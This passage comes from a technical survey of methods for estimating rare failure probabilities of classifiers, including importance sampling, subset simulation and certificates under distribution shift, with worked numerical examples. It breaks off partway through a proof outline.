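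Counting everything outside the rectangles as a failure would also give an upper bound, without a network. But the rectangles have a jagged boundary with many corners, and each extra corner can add a centre to the mixture. In an illustration with two real dominating points, this simpler method found 64 points, while Deep-PrAE found two. In tests on the artificial problem, where probabilities were as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴, both methods gave valid bounds, but the simpler method's bounds were up to 100 times more conservative.

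The larger test simulated a self-driving car following a human driver for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes in the human's acceleration. In one setting, Deep-PrAE used 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the simpler method. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸ would take about 400 seconds with Deep-PrAE and 3.7 months with plain simulation. The true probability was unknown, so this test is better evidence of the method's speed and consistency than of its accuracy.

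Whether orthogonal monotonicity holds for a deployment chain depends on the choice of variables. More blur and more noise usually make a picture harder to recognise, but exposure can be wrong in either direction, and sharpening can compensate for blur. The first-stage runs provide a partial check, because the assumption is false for any scene on which the classifier fails under some conditions but succeeds when every variable is more extreme. Without the assumption, Deep-PrAE does not guarantee an upper bound.

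An upper bound can be enough to accept a classifier but may not be enough to choose between two. If the bounds are 0.001 and 0.002, the classifier with the higher bound may still fail less often. In later work on Deep Importance Sampling, Arief, Cen and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are less useful in practice if they give only an upper bound. An earlier variant by Arief and colleagues keeps the centres found by Deep-PrAE but checks each draw against the real system. It was accurate on the artificial problem, where cross-entropy sampling with one normal distribution had missed half the probability. However, it has no guarantee against underestimation.

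### Rare outputs of language models

All the methods above need to find failures, which may be harder than estimating how common they are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two importance-sampling methods with two that extrapolate from ordinary runs. Each method estimated how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would receive the highest score when small language models with one, two or four layers were fed random text. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion runs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could use only 65,536 runs. Both importance-sampling methods did better on average than both extrapolation methods. The one that changed each input token's probability separately did best on the smaller models, and the one that took a random walk through whole inputs, adapted from an attack on language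 models, did best on the larger ones. Fitting a normal curve to the margin was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating an image classifier's margins this way. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that do not search for failures. If a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash function, finding an input that produced a particular output would be infeasible, but estimating the probability of that output would be easy. They connect the problem to changed inputs because failures too rare to appear in training can become much more common in use, especially if someone chooses inputs to cause them. However, their estimates apply only to the input distribution the analyst specifies, so a low probability under the training distribution does not rule out a high one under the deployment distribution.

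## Splitting a rare failure into more frequent steps

Importance sampling needs a good centre, which is hard to find when every pixel has its own noise. Subset simulation, also called importance splitting, works without one. It starts from ordinary random conditions, keeps those that bring the classifier closest to an error, varies them slightly, and repeats this until errors occur. The classifier experiments below use random noise around single inputs or inputs drawn at random from a fixed range, and none involves a real change of acquisition chain.

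### A product of larger probabilities

Choose a falling series of margins a₁ > a₂ > … > a_K = 0, called levels. A margin of zero or less is also below every earlier level, so the failure probability is a product:

p = P(g ≤ a₁) × P(g ≤ a₂ | g ≤ a₁) × … × P(g ≤ 0 | g ≤ a_K₋₁).

In the invented example, one input in ten has a margin of 1.72 or less. One in ten of those has a margin of 0.67 or less, and the classifier gets 13.5% of those wrong. The failure rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.00135. Estimating each factor to within 10% takes at most 900 independent draws, and the resulting estimate of the failure rate has an error of about 17%. Plain simulation needs about 25,000 draws for the same accuracy. However, the draws for the second and third factors are harder to obtain, because they must come from inputs with margins of at most 1.72 and 0.67, respectively.

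Levels can also use quantities other than the margin. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) estimates how often small changes to a picture alter the classifier's decision but leave the explanation, a map of the pixels that most influenced the decision, much the same. Its levels first require lower margins until the classifier fails, then require more similar explanations. An analyst who worries most about confident errors could likewise continue the levels from a margin of 0 to −2.

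### The algorithm

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, by Webb and colleagues, uses a version that chooses its levels as it goes. In standard normal space, it has these steps:

1. Draw N points at random and compute the margin at each.
2. Sort the points by margin. Set the level so that a tenth of them are at or below it, or set it to zero if that value would be negative.
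3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of points at or below the level.
4. If the level is zero, stop. The running estimate is the estimated failure probability.
5. Otherwise, discard the points above the level and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
6. Move every point by many steps of a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each position depends only on the one before. Then return to step 2.

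A simple chain proposes to move from u to

u′ = (u + sn)/√(1 + s²),

where n is a fresh standard normal vector and s sets the size of the move. If u is standard normal, so is u′, because its variance is (1 + s²)/(1 + s²) = 1. The chain accepts the move if the margin at u′ is at or below the current level, and otherwise stays at u. This rule preserves the distribution of points below the level, while copies of the same survivor gradually drift apart.

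In the invented example, the point (−1.5, 0.5) has a margin of 1.5, below the first level of 1.72. With s = 0.5 and n = (−0.6, 0.8), the proposal is (−1.61, 0.80). Its margin is 1.23, so the chain accepts it. With n = (0.4, −0.8), the proposal is (−1.16, 0.09). Its margin of 2.02 is above the level, so the chain rejects it and stays where it is. If s is too small, the copies stay close together, and if it is too large, the chain rejects nearly every move. Webb and colleagues adjust the size of the moves so that the chain accepts about 23% of them.

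Splitting uses no weights, so small errors in thousands of coordinates do not multiply as they do in importance sampling. An analyst can therefore include the sensor noise of every pixel alongside the chain variables, instead of summarising it in one normal variable. The noise has to be part of u and move with it, because drawing new noise at every run would change the margin of a point that had not moved.

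### From a proof to a probability

Formal verification checks whether any input in a given range violates a property, such as the property that small changes to a picture don't alter its class. Finding a violation doesn't show how common violations are, and proving that there are none can take far too long for a large network. Webb and colleagues estimate the probability of a violation when inputs follow a chosen distribution. Finding one violation still proves that the property is false, but finding none is only statistical evidence that it is true. Their algorithm would run forever if there were no violations, so they stop it and report zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

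They tested this on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already determined which of 500 properties of the network could be violated, and found 172. With 10,000 points and 1,000 chain moves per level, splitting gave the right answer for all 500. Plain simulation with ten billion draws missed the violations of eight properties. The two methods agreed closely for violations more common than about 3 in 10 million, where plain simulation was accurate enough to serve as a check.

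These settings require 10 million runs per level. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six levels, or 60 million runs. Even if the chains worked perfectly, that would be about a third of what plain simulation needs for the same accuracy. At 10⁻¹², splitting takes 120 million runs and plain simulation more than 90 trillion.

Where plain simulation was feasible, splitting also agreed with it on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on one with about two million parameters. CIFAR-10 pictures, which have about four times as many values as MNIST digits, needed longer chains. Webb and colleagues also trained an MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training also made failures rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 failures became more common after about 20 rounds. A low failure probability at one noise level may therefore be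 a poor guide to how often a network will fail with a noisier camera.

### Replacing one point at a time

In 2021, Tit and colleagues applied a variant called Last Particle, which discards only one point at each step. The point with the largest margin is the farthest from failure, and its margin becomes the new level. The algorithm replaces it with a copy of one of the other points, moved by a chain that stays below the level. Each step removes about 1/N of the remaining probability, so if it takes K replacements to bring every point to failure, the estimate is

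(1 − 1/N)^K.

Their pseudo-code has K − 1 as the exponent because its counter starts at 1. If every replacement is independent of the other points, the number of replacements follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p. The average estimate is then exactly p, and

relative error = √(p^(−1/N) − 1).

For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100, the average number of replacements is 100 × 13.82, or 1,382. With 40 chain moves per replacement, the estimate takes about 55,000 runs. Its relative error is √(10^0.06 − 1), or 38%.

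| Failure probability | Last Particle | Relative error | Plain simulation, same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00135 | 27,000 runs | 26% | 11,000 runs |
| 10⁻⁶ | 55,000 runs | 38% | 6.7 million runs |
| 10⁻¹² | 111,000 runs | 56% | 3.1 trillion runs |

Plain simulation needs fewer runs in the first row because its runs are independent, whereas Last Particle uses 40 runs for each new point. With 40 moves, the two methods need the same number of runs for the same error when the failure probability is about 4 in 10,000. To reduce the error at 10⁻⁶ to 10%, Last Particle needs about 1,400 points and 770,000 runs, compared with 100 million runs for plain simulation. Last Particle would need more runs than these figures suggest if 40 moves leave the new point close to the one it was copied from.

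The estimates are also skewed. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100, about 95% of them lie between 0.44 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, a range that extends much farther above the true value than below it. Breitung ran standard subset simulation 500 times on one of his test functions and found a similar skew. The logarithms of the estimates were close to normally distributed, so he advises calculating confidence intervals from the logarithms.

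### A test against a critical probability

Often the user only needs to know whether p is below some critical probability. Tit and colleagues test this by capping the number of replacements. The network passes if the level is still above zero when the algorithm reaches the cap. They choose the cap so that a network whose failure probability equals the critical one has only a small chance of passing, such as 1%. With two points and a critical probability of 10⁻³⁰, the cap is 167 replacements, while a network exactly at the critical probability needs 138 on average to reach level zero. At 40 moves per replacement, the test takes at most about 6,700 runs.

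The 1% limit holds for any number of points, even two, whereas many statistical guarantees hold only for large samples. But it assumes that each replacement is independent of the other points. Real chains only approach this independence as the number of moves grows to infinity, so the guarantee is not exact for chains of finite length.

Two points are enough for the test but far too few for an estimate. At 10⁻³⁰, the standard deviation of the estimate would be about 30 million times the true value. The test is also strict with so few points, since a network needs a failure probability of about 10⁻³⁶ to have an even chance of passing. With 20 points this rises to 10⁻³², but the test takes nine times as many runs. Tit and colleagues calculate that their procedure takes about one ten-thousandth of the computation that Webb and colleagues' procedure does. Much of the difference arises because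 their yes-or-no test uses two points, while Webb and colleagues use about 1,000 to produce an estimate.

They compared the test with ERAN, a formal verifier, on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 networks to recommend turns. Checking five properties of each network gave 225 cases. The critical probability was 10⁻⁵⁰.

| | ERAN proved the property | ERAN refuted it | ERAN gave no answer |
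|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Failed the test | 0 | 103 | 4 |

Early slides from LinkMedia list the same nine errors as the final paper. The slides add that the test found a violation in four of the six cases ERAN left undecided. Anyone can confirm such a violation by running the network on the input that caused it. The test was also faster than ERAN on four of the five properties.

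In the nine cases, the network passed the test even though some input violates the property. Tit and colleagues conclude that these violations are rarer than the critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Violations that rare would practically never occur by chance, but passing the test does not prove that none exist.

The chains may instead have missed larger failure regions. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. If inputs are uniformly distributed, a cube with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ covers only 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range, which is too fine for the single-precision numbers that many networks use. A very thin region could be that improbable, but so many of them would be surprising. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions, so bad luck is unlikely, but the chains could have missed the same regions every time. Sampling around the violations that ERAN found would show which explanation is right.

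On MNIST, Tit and colleagues compared the test with DeepPoly, a faster verifier that can prove a property but cannot refute one. With noise of up to 0.015 per pixel, 99% of digits passed the test and DeepPoly verified 82%. With noise of up to 0.1, 85% passed and DeepPoly verified 22%. The proportion of digits with no violation should lie between the two. For ImageNet, they used a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and 100 pictures that each network classified correctly. The test averaged about 1,000 to 1,500 runs per picture. With the weakest noise, 71% of pictures passed for one network and 81% for the other. With noise three times as strong, 50% and 59% passed. Splitting can thus handle pictures too large for the attack-driven sampling in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*.

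Hypothesis tests are still used for this purpose. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) propose tower robustness, a measure that uses a hypothesis test to assess networks before deployment. They aim to balance computation and precision better than existing methods do.

### Using the gradient to move the points

A random move in thousands of dimensions rarely lowers the margin much, because most directions have little effect on it. In 2023, Tit and colleagues used the network's gradient to choose better moves. Their chains need a smooth distribution, but a level cuts the distribution off abruptly. They therefore replaced the levels with a density proportional to

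f(u) exp(−λ max(g(u), 0)).

At λ = 0, this is the original density f. As λ grows, points with positive margins lose weight until only failures remain. Each increase from λ to λ′ multiplies the running estimate by the average of exp(−(λ′ − λ) max(g(u), 0)) over the current points. For example, when λ increases from 0 to 1, a failure contributes 1 to the average and a point with margin 3 contributes 0.05.

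Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves each point as if it were a ball rolling over a landscape that slopes down towards probable points with low margins. The ball starts with a random velocity and rolls for several short time steps, with the gradient supplying the force. The method then accepts or rejects the final position to correct for the error from the time steps. A simpler version, called Langevin, uses a single time step.

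For one MNIST digit with uniform noise, the failure probability was about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Webb and colleagues' method needed at least 500 moves per level to reach this value, while the gradient method needed about ten and its estimates varied less. The reduction in computation is smaller than 50-fold, because a gradient counts as two runs and one Hamiltonian move can use several gradients. The comparison of variability is also a little unfair to the older method, which had only 8 or 16 points in the tests with the longest chains. The Langevin version did slightly better than the full Hamiltonian one.

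Chains that were too short gave estimates that were too low, which would make a classifier look safer than it is. In a test with one ImageNet picture and the ResNet18 network, the failure probability was about 10⁻⁸, but Webb and colleagues' method returned zero even with many points and long chains. A simple precaution is to lengthen the chains until the estimate stops rising.

The reference value for the MNIST digit came from a long run of the new sampler itself, so it is not an independent check. For a digit with stronger noise and a failure probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, plain simulation could have provided an independent check with about 600 million runs, far fewer than the five billion Webb and colleagues had used for an MNIST network of similar size. Tit and colleagues checked their method on a linear function with known failure probabilities. The gradient clearly helped at a failure probability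 of 10⁻¹², but at 10⁻⁶ its advantage was small and disappeared as the number of runs increased. Tit and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average and converges as the number of points grows, but give no guarantee for a finite number.

A camera model with ten chain variables probably needs gradients less than a model with noise on every pixel does. JPEG rounding also makes many gradients zero, which is not a problem for random moves. The gradient method does not work for random forests because their outputs change in jumps.

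Two newer samplers move a set of points and use importance sampling. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) moves the points by invertible transformations, so their density remains known and can be used to calculate the importance weights. *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling* (2026) moves a group of points with or without gradients, fits a mixture of normal distributions to them, and samples from the mixture. In a test with an elliptical failure region, using gradients concentrated the points more sharply near the boundary, especially in small groups. But the failure probability was 0.0676, which plain simulation can estimate to within 10% in about 1,400 runs. The test therefore provides little evidence about rare failures, and it didn't involve a classifier.

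### When the levels lead away from failure

Splitting works well if the points closest to failure at one level lead to the most important failures at the next. Breitung objects that they may not, citing his piecewise-linear example, which misled one of the earlier searches for the design point. In this example, the margin is the smaller of two functions, one reaching zero at u₁ = 4 and the other at u₂ = 5. The failures at u₁ = 4 make up 99% of the failure probability, but the second function falls more steeply near the origin.

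At the level that 10% of random points reach, about half of those points are on the route towards u₁ = 4. At the 1% level, only about one in 100 is, because the second function has dropped sharply by then. Breitung used 500 points and kept 50 at each level, so at the 1% level an average of only half a point remains on this route. A run with no points left on this route gives an estimate near Φ(−5), the same wrong answer as the search that went in the wrong direction.

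The formula for the margin can also change the estimate, even when the failure boundary stays the same. Breitung reports that rewriting one part of a limit-state function changed the estimate from Φ(−4) to Φ(−5). His printed formula would not have this effect, because the rewritten part is already the smaller one near the origin, but multiplying that part by 100 would. FORM's β is the same for both formulas.

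Applying the same increasing function to every margin does not affect the usual algorithm, which uses only the ranking of the points. Margins computed from raw scores and from predicted probabilities therefore give the same ranking when there are two classes, but may not when there are more. Raw scores are safer because, in single precision, the margin between predicted probabilities rounds to exactly 1 once the raw margin exceeds about 17, and the algorithm cannot rank tied points.

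Breitung's objection applies to classifiers with several wrong classes, because their margin is the smallest of several pairwise margins. In a photo of a fox, blur might quickly reduce the margin of "fox" over "dog" and then have little further effect, while overexposure might leave the margin over "cat" unchanged until the bright areas reach the sensor's limit and lose detail. Pixel noise around a nearly flat boundary is less likely to cause this problem. Splitting agreed with plain simulation in Webb and colleagues' experiments, which is reassuring, but the comparison covers only failures common enough for plain simulation to measure.

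Breitung also tested a function with four equally near design points. Of 50 runs, nine found all four, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single point. He warns that missing some of them may make the estimate too low. The estimate can still be right if the failure regions are symmetric, as in the earlier exposure example, where the classifier fails when u is at least 3 or at most −3. Suppose all the points for dark pictures disappear after the first level. That level has already counted both sides, and the later conditional probabilities are the same on each, so the estimate is still about 0.0027, unlike the estimate from importance sampling centred on one side. However, the analyst would not learn that the classifier fails on dark pictures, and when the regions differ, losing one can also distort the estimate.

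Breitung recommends using subset simulation only if a different method can confirm the result. One can search for the nearest failure from several starting points, or with an attack, and compare Φ(−β) with the splitting estimate. In his piecewise-linear example, a search that finds the failure at distance 4 gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, so a splitting estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would be doubtful. For small piecewise-linear networks, the exhaustive search by Bai and colleagues can show whether splitting has missed a failure region.

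The analyst can also run splitting separately for each likely wrong class, using only the margin between that class and the correct one. In the piecewise-linear example, each function on its own falls steadily in one direction, so both runs would move toward the right region. The sum of the two probabilities is an upper limit on the total failure probability and, in this example, almost equal to it. With 1,000 classes, separate runs for all of them would take a lot of computation, so it makes sense to start with the few classes that most often come second for a given picture.

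## When the deployment distribution is itself uncertain

All the estimates so far take the distribution of scenes and chain variables as given. In practice, an analyst fits it to a few measurements, borrows it from old test data or partly guesses it, and more simulation cannot correct an error in it. The estimated failure probability may be wrong by a factor of two or three if she knows the form of the distribution and has measured its parameters, or by a factor of a thousand if she knows only that the true distribution is close to the assumed one. The experiments below concern mechanical structures, altered class frequencies, and pictures that researchers recoloured in software, and none involves a real change of acquisition chain.

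### Parameters estimated from a few measurements

In the invented example, load has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the failure probability is 0.00135. Suppose the mean comes from 20 scenes that the analyst recorded through both chains. The average of 20 loads has a standard error of 0.6/√20 = 0.134, so with 95% confidence the true mean is below 1 + 1.645 × 0.134 = 1.22. At that value,

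β = 4 − 1.22 = 2.78, and p = Φ(−2.78) ≈ 0.0027,

which is twice the original estimate. The same error does more harm when failures are rarer. If mean strength were 6, β would fall from 5 to 4.78 and the failure probability would triple. As a rough rule, lowering β by a small amount c multiplies the failure probability by e^(βc).

This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the standard deviation of the load. If she estimates it from the same 20 scenes, its 95% upper limit is 0.82. With that value and a mean load of 1, the failure probability is 0.0045, more than three times the original estimate. The error in the standard deviation therefore matters more here than the error in the mean.

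Der Kiureghian (2001), in *Analysis of Structural Reliability under Model and Statistical Uncertainties*, derives point, predictive and bound estimates for this situation. The point estimate here is 0.00135, and the bound for an uncertain mean is 0.0027. A predictive estimate averages the failure probability over the plausible values of the parameters. Uncertainty about the mean load adds 0.134² = 0.018 to the variance of the margin, so β becomes 3/√1.018 = 2.97 and the failure probability becomes 0.0015. Der Kiureghian (2008), in *Analysis of structural reliability under parameter uncertainties*, calls this β the predictive reliability index.

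The predictive estimate is only 9% above the point estimate, but like the fleet average discussed earlier, it may not describe any one camera. If a camera's true mean load is 1.22, its failure rate will be 0.0027 for as long as it is in use, so anyone deciding whether to accept that camera needs the bound.

Both estimates still assume a normal load, and a lognormal load with the same mean and standard deviation gave 0.0058. *Risk analysis, uncertainty and robust decision-making* (Bousquet, 2022), a set of slides, covers cases with too few measurements to justify any particular distribution. One method it includes is Wilks' formula, which uses the largest measurement as a limit. If a fraction γ of all loads fall below some level, the chance that n independent measurements all fall below it is γⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, we can be 95% confident that the largest of 59 measured loads exceeds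 at least 95% of all loads. With 20 measurements, that share drops to 86%. Only 3.6% of loads are as heavy as the one at the example's design point, 2.08, so there is an almost even chance that 20 measurements include none that heavy. Setting a limit that at most one load in 1,000 exceeds would take about 3,000 measurements for the same confidence.

Bousquet also mentions algorithms that look for the most harmful dependence between variables. The example is simple enough to work out by hand. Whatever the dependence, a failure requires either a strength of at most 2.33 or a load of at least 2.33, because otherwise the strength exceeds the load. These events have probabilities of 1.8% and 1.3%, so the failure probability cannot exceed 3.2%. This limit is 24 times the failure probability for independent variables with the same two normal distributions.

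### More measurements or more simulations

An estimated failure probability contains an error from the limited number of measurements and another from the limited number of simulation runs. Surget, Dubreuil and colleagues (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis based trade-off between probabilistic model identification and statistical estimation*, propose a way to decide which to reduce first. In slides on an earlier version, Surget and colleagues set out the following steps:

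1. Create new sets of measurements by drawing at random from the original set, with replacement. This is known as the bootstrap.
2. Fit an input distribution to each set.
3. Run the simulation under each fitted distribution. All the simulations start from uniform random numbers, which the Rosenblatt transformation converts to each distribution, so that the random numbers do not depend on the measurements.
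4. Calculate what share of the estimate's variance comes from the measurements and what share from the random numbers. These shares are called Sobol' indices.
5. Spend the next part of the budget on the source with the larger share.

In the invented example, with only the mean load uncertain, estimating it from 20 measurements gives the failure probability a relative error of about 44%. Plain simulation with N runs adds a relative error of √(740/N), which is also 44% at about 3,800 runs. Below that number, adding runs helps most. At 74,000 runs, the limited number of measurements accounts for 95% of the variance, and another million runs would hardly improve the estimate. Reducing the error from the measurements to 10% would take about 390 scenes recorded through both chains.

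Repeating the simulation for every resampled set takes a lot of computation. The 2025 method uses importance sampling to reduce the number of runs. How likely given conditions are does not affect whether they cause a failure, so the method can reuse a run made under one fitted distribution for another by changing the run's weight.

The rule compares shares of variance but ignores how long each recording or simulation run takes, which the earlier slides leave for future work. This matters a great deal for a camera, because recording a scene twice may take minutes and a simulation run may take a millisecond. The bootstrap also can't detect a wrong choice of distribution. If the analyst fits a normal curve to every resampled set, the results will vary with the mean and standard deviation but will never show that the load is lognormal.

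### Reweighting old test data

The analyst can sometimes use labelled pictures from the training chain in place of labelled ones from the deployment chain. As in importance sampling, each picture counts in proportion to the density ratio w = q/p, where p and q are now the densities of the training and deployment distributions. But here the analyst did not choose the training distribution, and it may be a poor one to sample from.

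Suppose the distributions differ only in one feature x, such as the logarithm of brightness. Let x be standard normal in the old data and normal with mean δ and variance 1 in the new data. Then

w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2).

The average of e^(tx) for a standard normal x is e^(t²/2), so the average squared weight over the old data is

E[w²] = e^(−δ²) E[e^(2δx)] = e^(−δ²) e^(2δ²) = e^(δ²).

If errors are unrelated to x, reweighting multiplies the variance of the estimated error rate by about e^(δ²). The n old pictures then give an estimate about as precise as n/e^(δ²) pictures from the new distribution would. This number is called the effective sample size.

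| Shift in standard deviations (δ) | Loss factor | Effective size of 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | 183 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

The factors multiply across independent features, so ten features that each shift by one standard deviation give a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Changes in class frequencies usually give much smaller factors. If foxes rise from 10% to 50% of the pictures, each fox picture gets a weight of 5 and every other picture a weight of 0.56. The average squared weight is 2.8, so 10,000 weighted pictures give an estimate about as precise as 3,600 pictures drawn from the deployment distribution would.

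The effective sample size can overstate how precisely the failure probability is estimated, because failures often occur among the pictures that were rarest in the old data. Suppose δ is 2 and the classifier fails whenever x is 3 or more. The failure probability is 0.00135 in the old data and 16% in the new. The 10,000 old pictures contain only 13 or 14 failures, and the reweighted estimate has a relative error of 43%. Labelling 29 pictures from the new distribution would give the same relative error, although the effective sample size is 183.

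An effective sample size calculated from the observed weights can also mislead. It is never less than 1, even when the formula gives 0.01, as it does for 100 pictures and δ = 3. Such a small sample usually contains none of the pictures with enormous weights, so the observed weights look harmless.

Reweighting cannot estimate the error rate on kinds of pictures that the old camera never produced, because the old data contain no examples to reweight. Suppose the old camera never went above ISO 1600, and 5% of the new camera's pictures are at ISO 6400. If the reweighted error rate on the other 95% is 2%, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 6.9%, depending on how many of the ISO 6400 pictures the classifier gets wrong.

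This may apply to every picture from a new acquisition chain. In the iPad example from steganalysis, one program filled in missing colours by averaging neighbouring pixels, which leaves an exact relation between pixel values before compression. The other program's pictures do not generally satisfy that relation, so no weighting of the first program's pictures could reproduce them. An analyst can still reweight by a few chain variables, such as brightness and noise, but she must then assume that pictures with the same values of these variables are equally hard for the classifier whichever chain they came from. Only labelled pictures from the new chain can test that assumption.

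### When only the distance is known

An analyst may not know how the deployment distribution Q differs from the assumed distribution P, but may be willing to assume a limit on the distance between them. The worst case is then the classifier's highest failure probability under any Q within that limit.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Failure is one such event, so if its probability is p under P and the distance is at most d, its probability under Q is at most p + d. Q reaches this limit if it moves a probability of d from successes to failures. With d = 0.01 and an estimate of 10⁻⁶ for p, the failure probability under Q could be as high as 0.010001.

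The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) when x comes from Q. Suppose it is at most ρ. Sorting all inputs into failures and successes cannot increase the divergence, so the failure probabilities p under P and q under Q must satisfy

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

The worst q is the value above p that makes the two sides equal. The distribution Q that gives this value multiplies the density of every failing input by q/p and that of every other input by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The last column of the following table gives the failure probability if the only change is a shift of 0.14 standard deviations in one normal variable towards a flat failure boundary. This shift also has a divergence of 0.01, because shifting the mean by δ standard deviations gives a divergence of δ²/2.

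| Estimate under P | Worst case, total variation 0.01 | Worst case, divergence 0.01 | Mean shift, divergence 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.145 | 0.127 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 0.0016 | 0.000002 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.010 | 0.0008 | 0.000000002 |

The two worst-case columns are not directly comparable, since a divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation of up to 0.07. But both show that the smallest estimates are the most sensitive to a change in the distribution. A divergence of 0.01 can multiply an estimate of 0.1 by almost 1.5, one of 10⁻³ by 8 and one of 10⁻⁶ by 1,600. A change that affects one picture in 640 barely alters the distribution as a whole, but it can raise the failure probability from one in a million to about one in 640. Improving the classifier enough to reduce the estimate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would only halve the worst case at this divergence.

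The usual reply is that physical knowledge of the chain rules out most of these worst cases. Under the worst Q, exactly the inputs that this classifier gets wrong become 1,600 times as common, while the relative frequencies of all other inputs stay the same. A lens or a noise reduction program is unlikely to have that effect, because it has no connection to the classifier's errors. If the analyst knows that the change is a slight shift in gain, the last column applies, and an estimate of 10⁻⁶ only doubles.

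This reply is convincing for variations in parts of the chain that the analyst has modelled, but weaker for conditions she left out, such as a dirty lens or a faulty software update. If a fraction c of the pictures come from such conditions, and the classifier could fail on all of them, the failure probability may be as high as (1 − c)p + c, which is practically the total variation bound. To support an estimate of 10⁻⁶, she would need evidence that c is no larger than about one in a million, which means roughly three million pictures with no unmodelled conditions. Physical knowledge can justify a small factor on the modelled part of the failure probability, but she needs a separate limit for the unmodelled part.

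Bousquet describes a less pessimistic use of distance. The analyst changes one feature of the distribution, such as a quantile, and looks for the distribution with the new value that is closest to the original in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the invented example, 95% of loads are below 1.99. Suppose an engineer suspects the true figure is 2.3. To get the nearest distribution, the engineer moves the loads between 1.99 and 2.3, which are 3.5% of the total, up to 2.3 and leaves the rest alone. The failure probability rises from 0.00135 to 0.0016. Bousquet's method also smooths the result to avoid piling up probability at a single value. The method shows how sensitive the estimate is to a plausible mistake, but it does not give an upper bound, because other distributions with the same quantile could give a higher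 failure probability.

### Certified accuracy under a bounded shift

A certificate is a proven limit on how far accuracy can fall when the distribution changes by at most a given distance. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive one that treats the classifier as a black box. They use the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H² = ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx,

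which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. If the error rate under P is e, and s stands for H²(2 − H²), their bound on the error rate under Q is

e + 2√(s(1 − s)e(1 − e)) + s(1 − 2e).

For error rates, some distribution at that distance reaches this bound exactly, so the bound can be loose only because it covers every Q within the distance. The following table applies the bound to a classifier with a 5% error rate. The third column gives the highest error rate that a mean shift of the size in each row could cause for any classifier with 5% error before the shift.

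| Shift of one normal variable | Hellinger distance | Highest error from this shift | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 standard deviations | 0.1 | 9% | 13% |
| 0.87 standard deviations | 0.3 | 22% | 37% |
| 1.52 standard deviations | 0.5 | 45% | 66% |

In this case, the bound is therefore loose by a factor of about 1.5 for ordinary error rates, but it is far looser for rare failures. When the estimate is 10⁻⁶, a distance of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.005, whereas the mean shift with that distance, 0.14 standard deviations, at most doubles the estimate.

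Weber and colleagues calculated certificates for large networks on two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and two text datasets, Yelp reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. They describe their ImageNet bound as the first of its kind tight enough to be useful. Earlier certificates required smooth networks and had not been calculated for datasets larger than MNIST. In tests of small networks on artificial data, the older bounds loosened as the networks grew, while the new one hardly changed because it depends only on the mean and variance of the loss.

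The bounds held for 100,000 random changes to the class frequencies of CIFAR-10 and Yelp, but were clearly above the observed error rates. Part of the gap arises because random changes are rarely the worst ones, and the rest because the bound covers every kind of mismatch, not just changes in class frequencies. For example, suppose two equally common classes change to 70% and 30%, and the overall error rate was 5% before the change. Even if all the errors were in the class that became more common, the new error rate would be 7%, while the certified bound for this change, which has a Hellinger distance of 0.145, is 17%.

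In another test, the bound was quite tight. The researchers coloured the MNIST digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red, and trained a classifier to separate the two groups. It relied on colour and failed when they swapped the colours. They then mixed a fraction γ of ordinary digits with a fraction 1 − γ of swapped ones. If the classifier is always right on the ordinary digits and always wrong on the swapped ones, its error rate is 1 − γ, exactly the value the formula gives. The two agree because of the test's design, in which every swapped digit causes an error.

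The certificates have two practical problems. First, the finite-sample formula as printed reduces to the observed error rate when the distance is zero, so it makes no allowance for sampling error in the test score. The inequality that Weber and colleagues use for the mean would add 1.6 percentage points for 10,000 labelled inputs at their confidence level of 99%. Second, the user has to supply the distance, and Weber and colleagues call estimating it from real data largely an open problem. The distance between two real acquisition chains may well be 1, in which case there is no guarantee.

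Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid the problem of distributions without common inputs by using the Wasserstein distance. They measure the distance between two pictures by how much of a particular transformation, such as a change of colour balance, turns one into the other. They also alter the classifier, so that it applies a random transformation to each picture before classifying it. The proof has three steps:

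1. Pair each old picture with a new one so that the average distance between them is at most ε.
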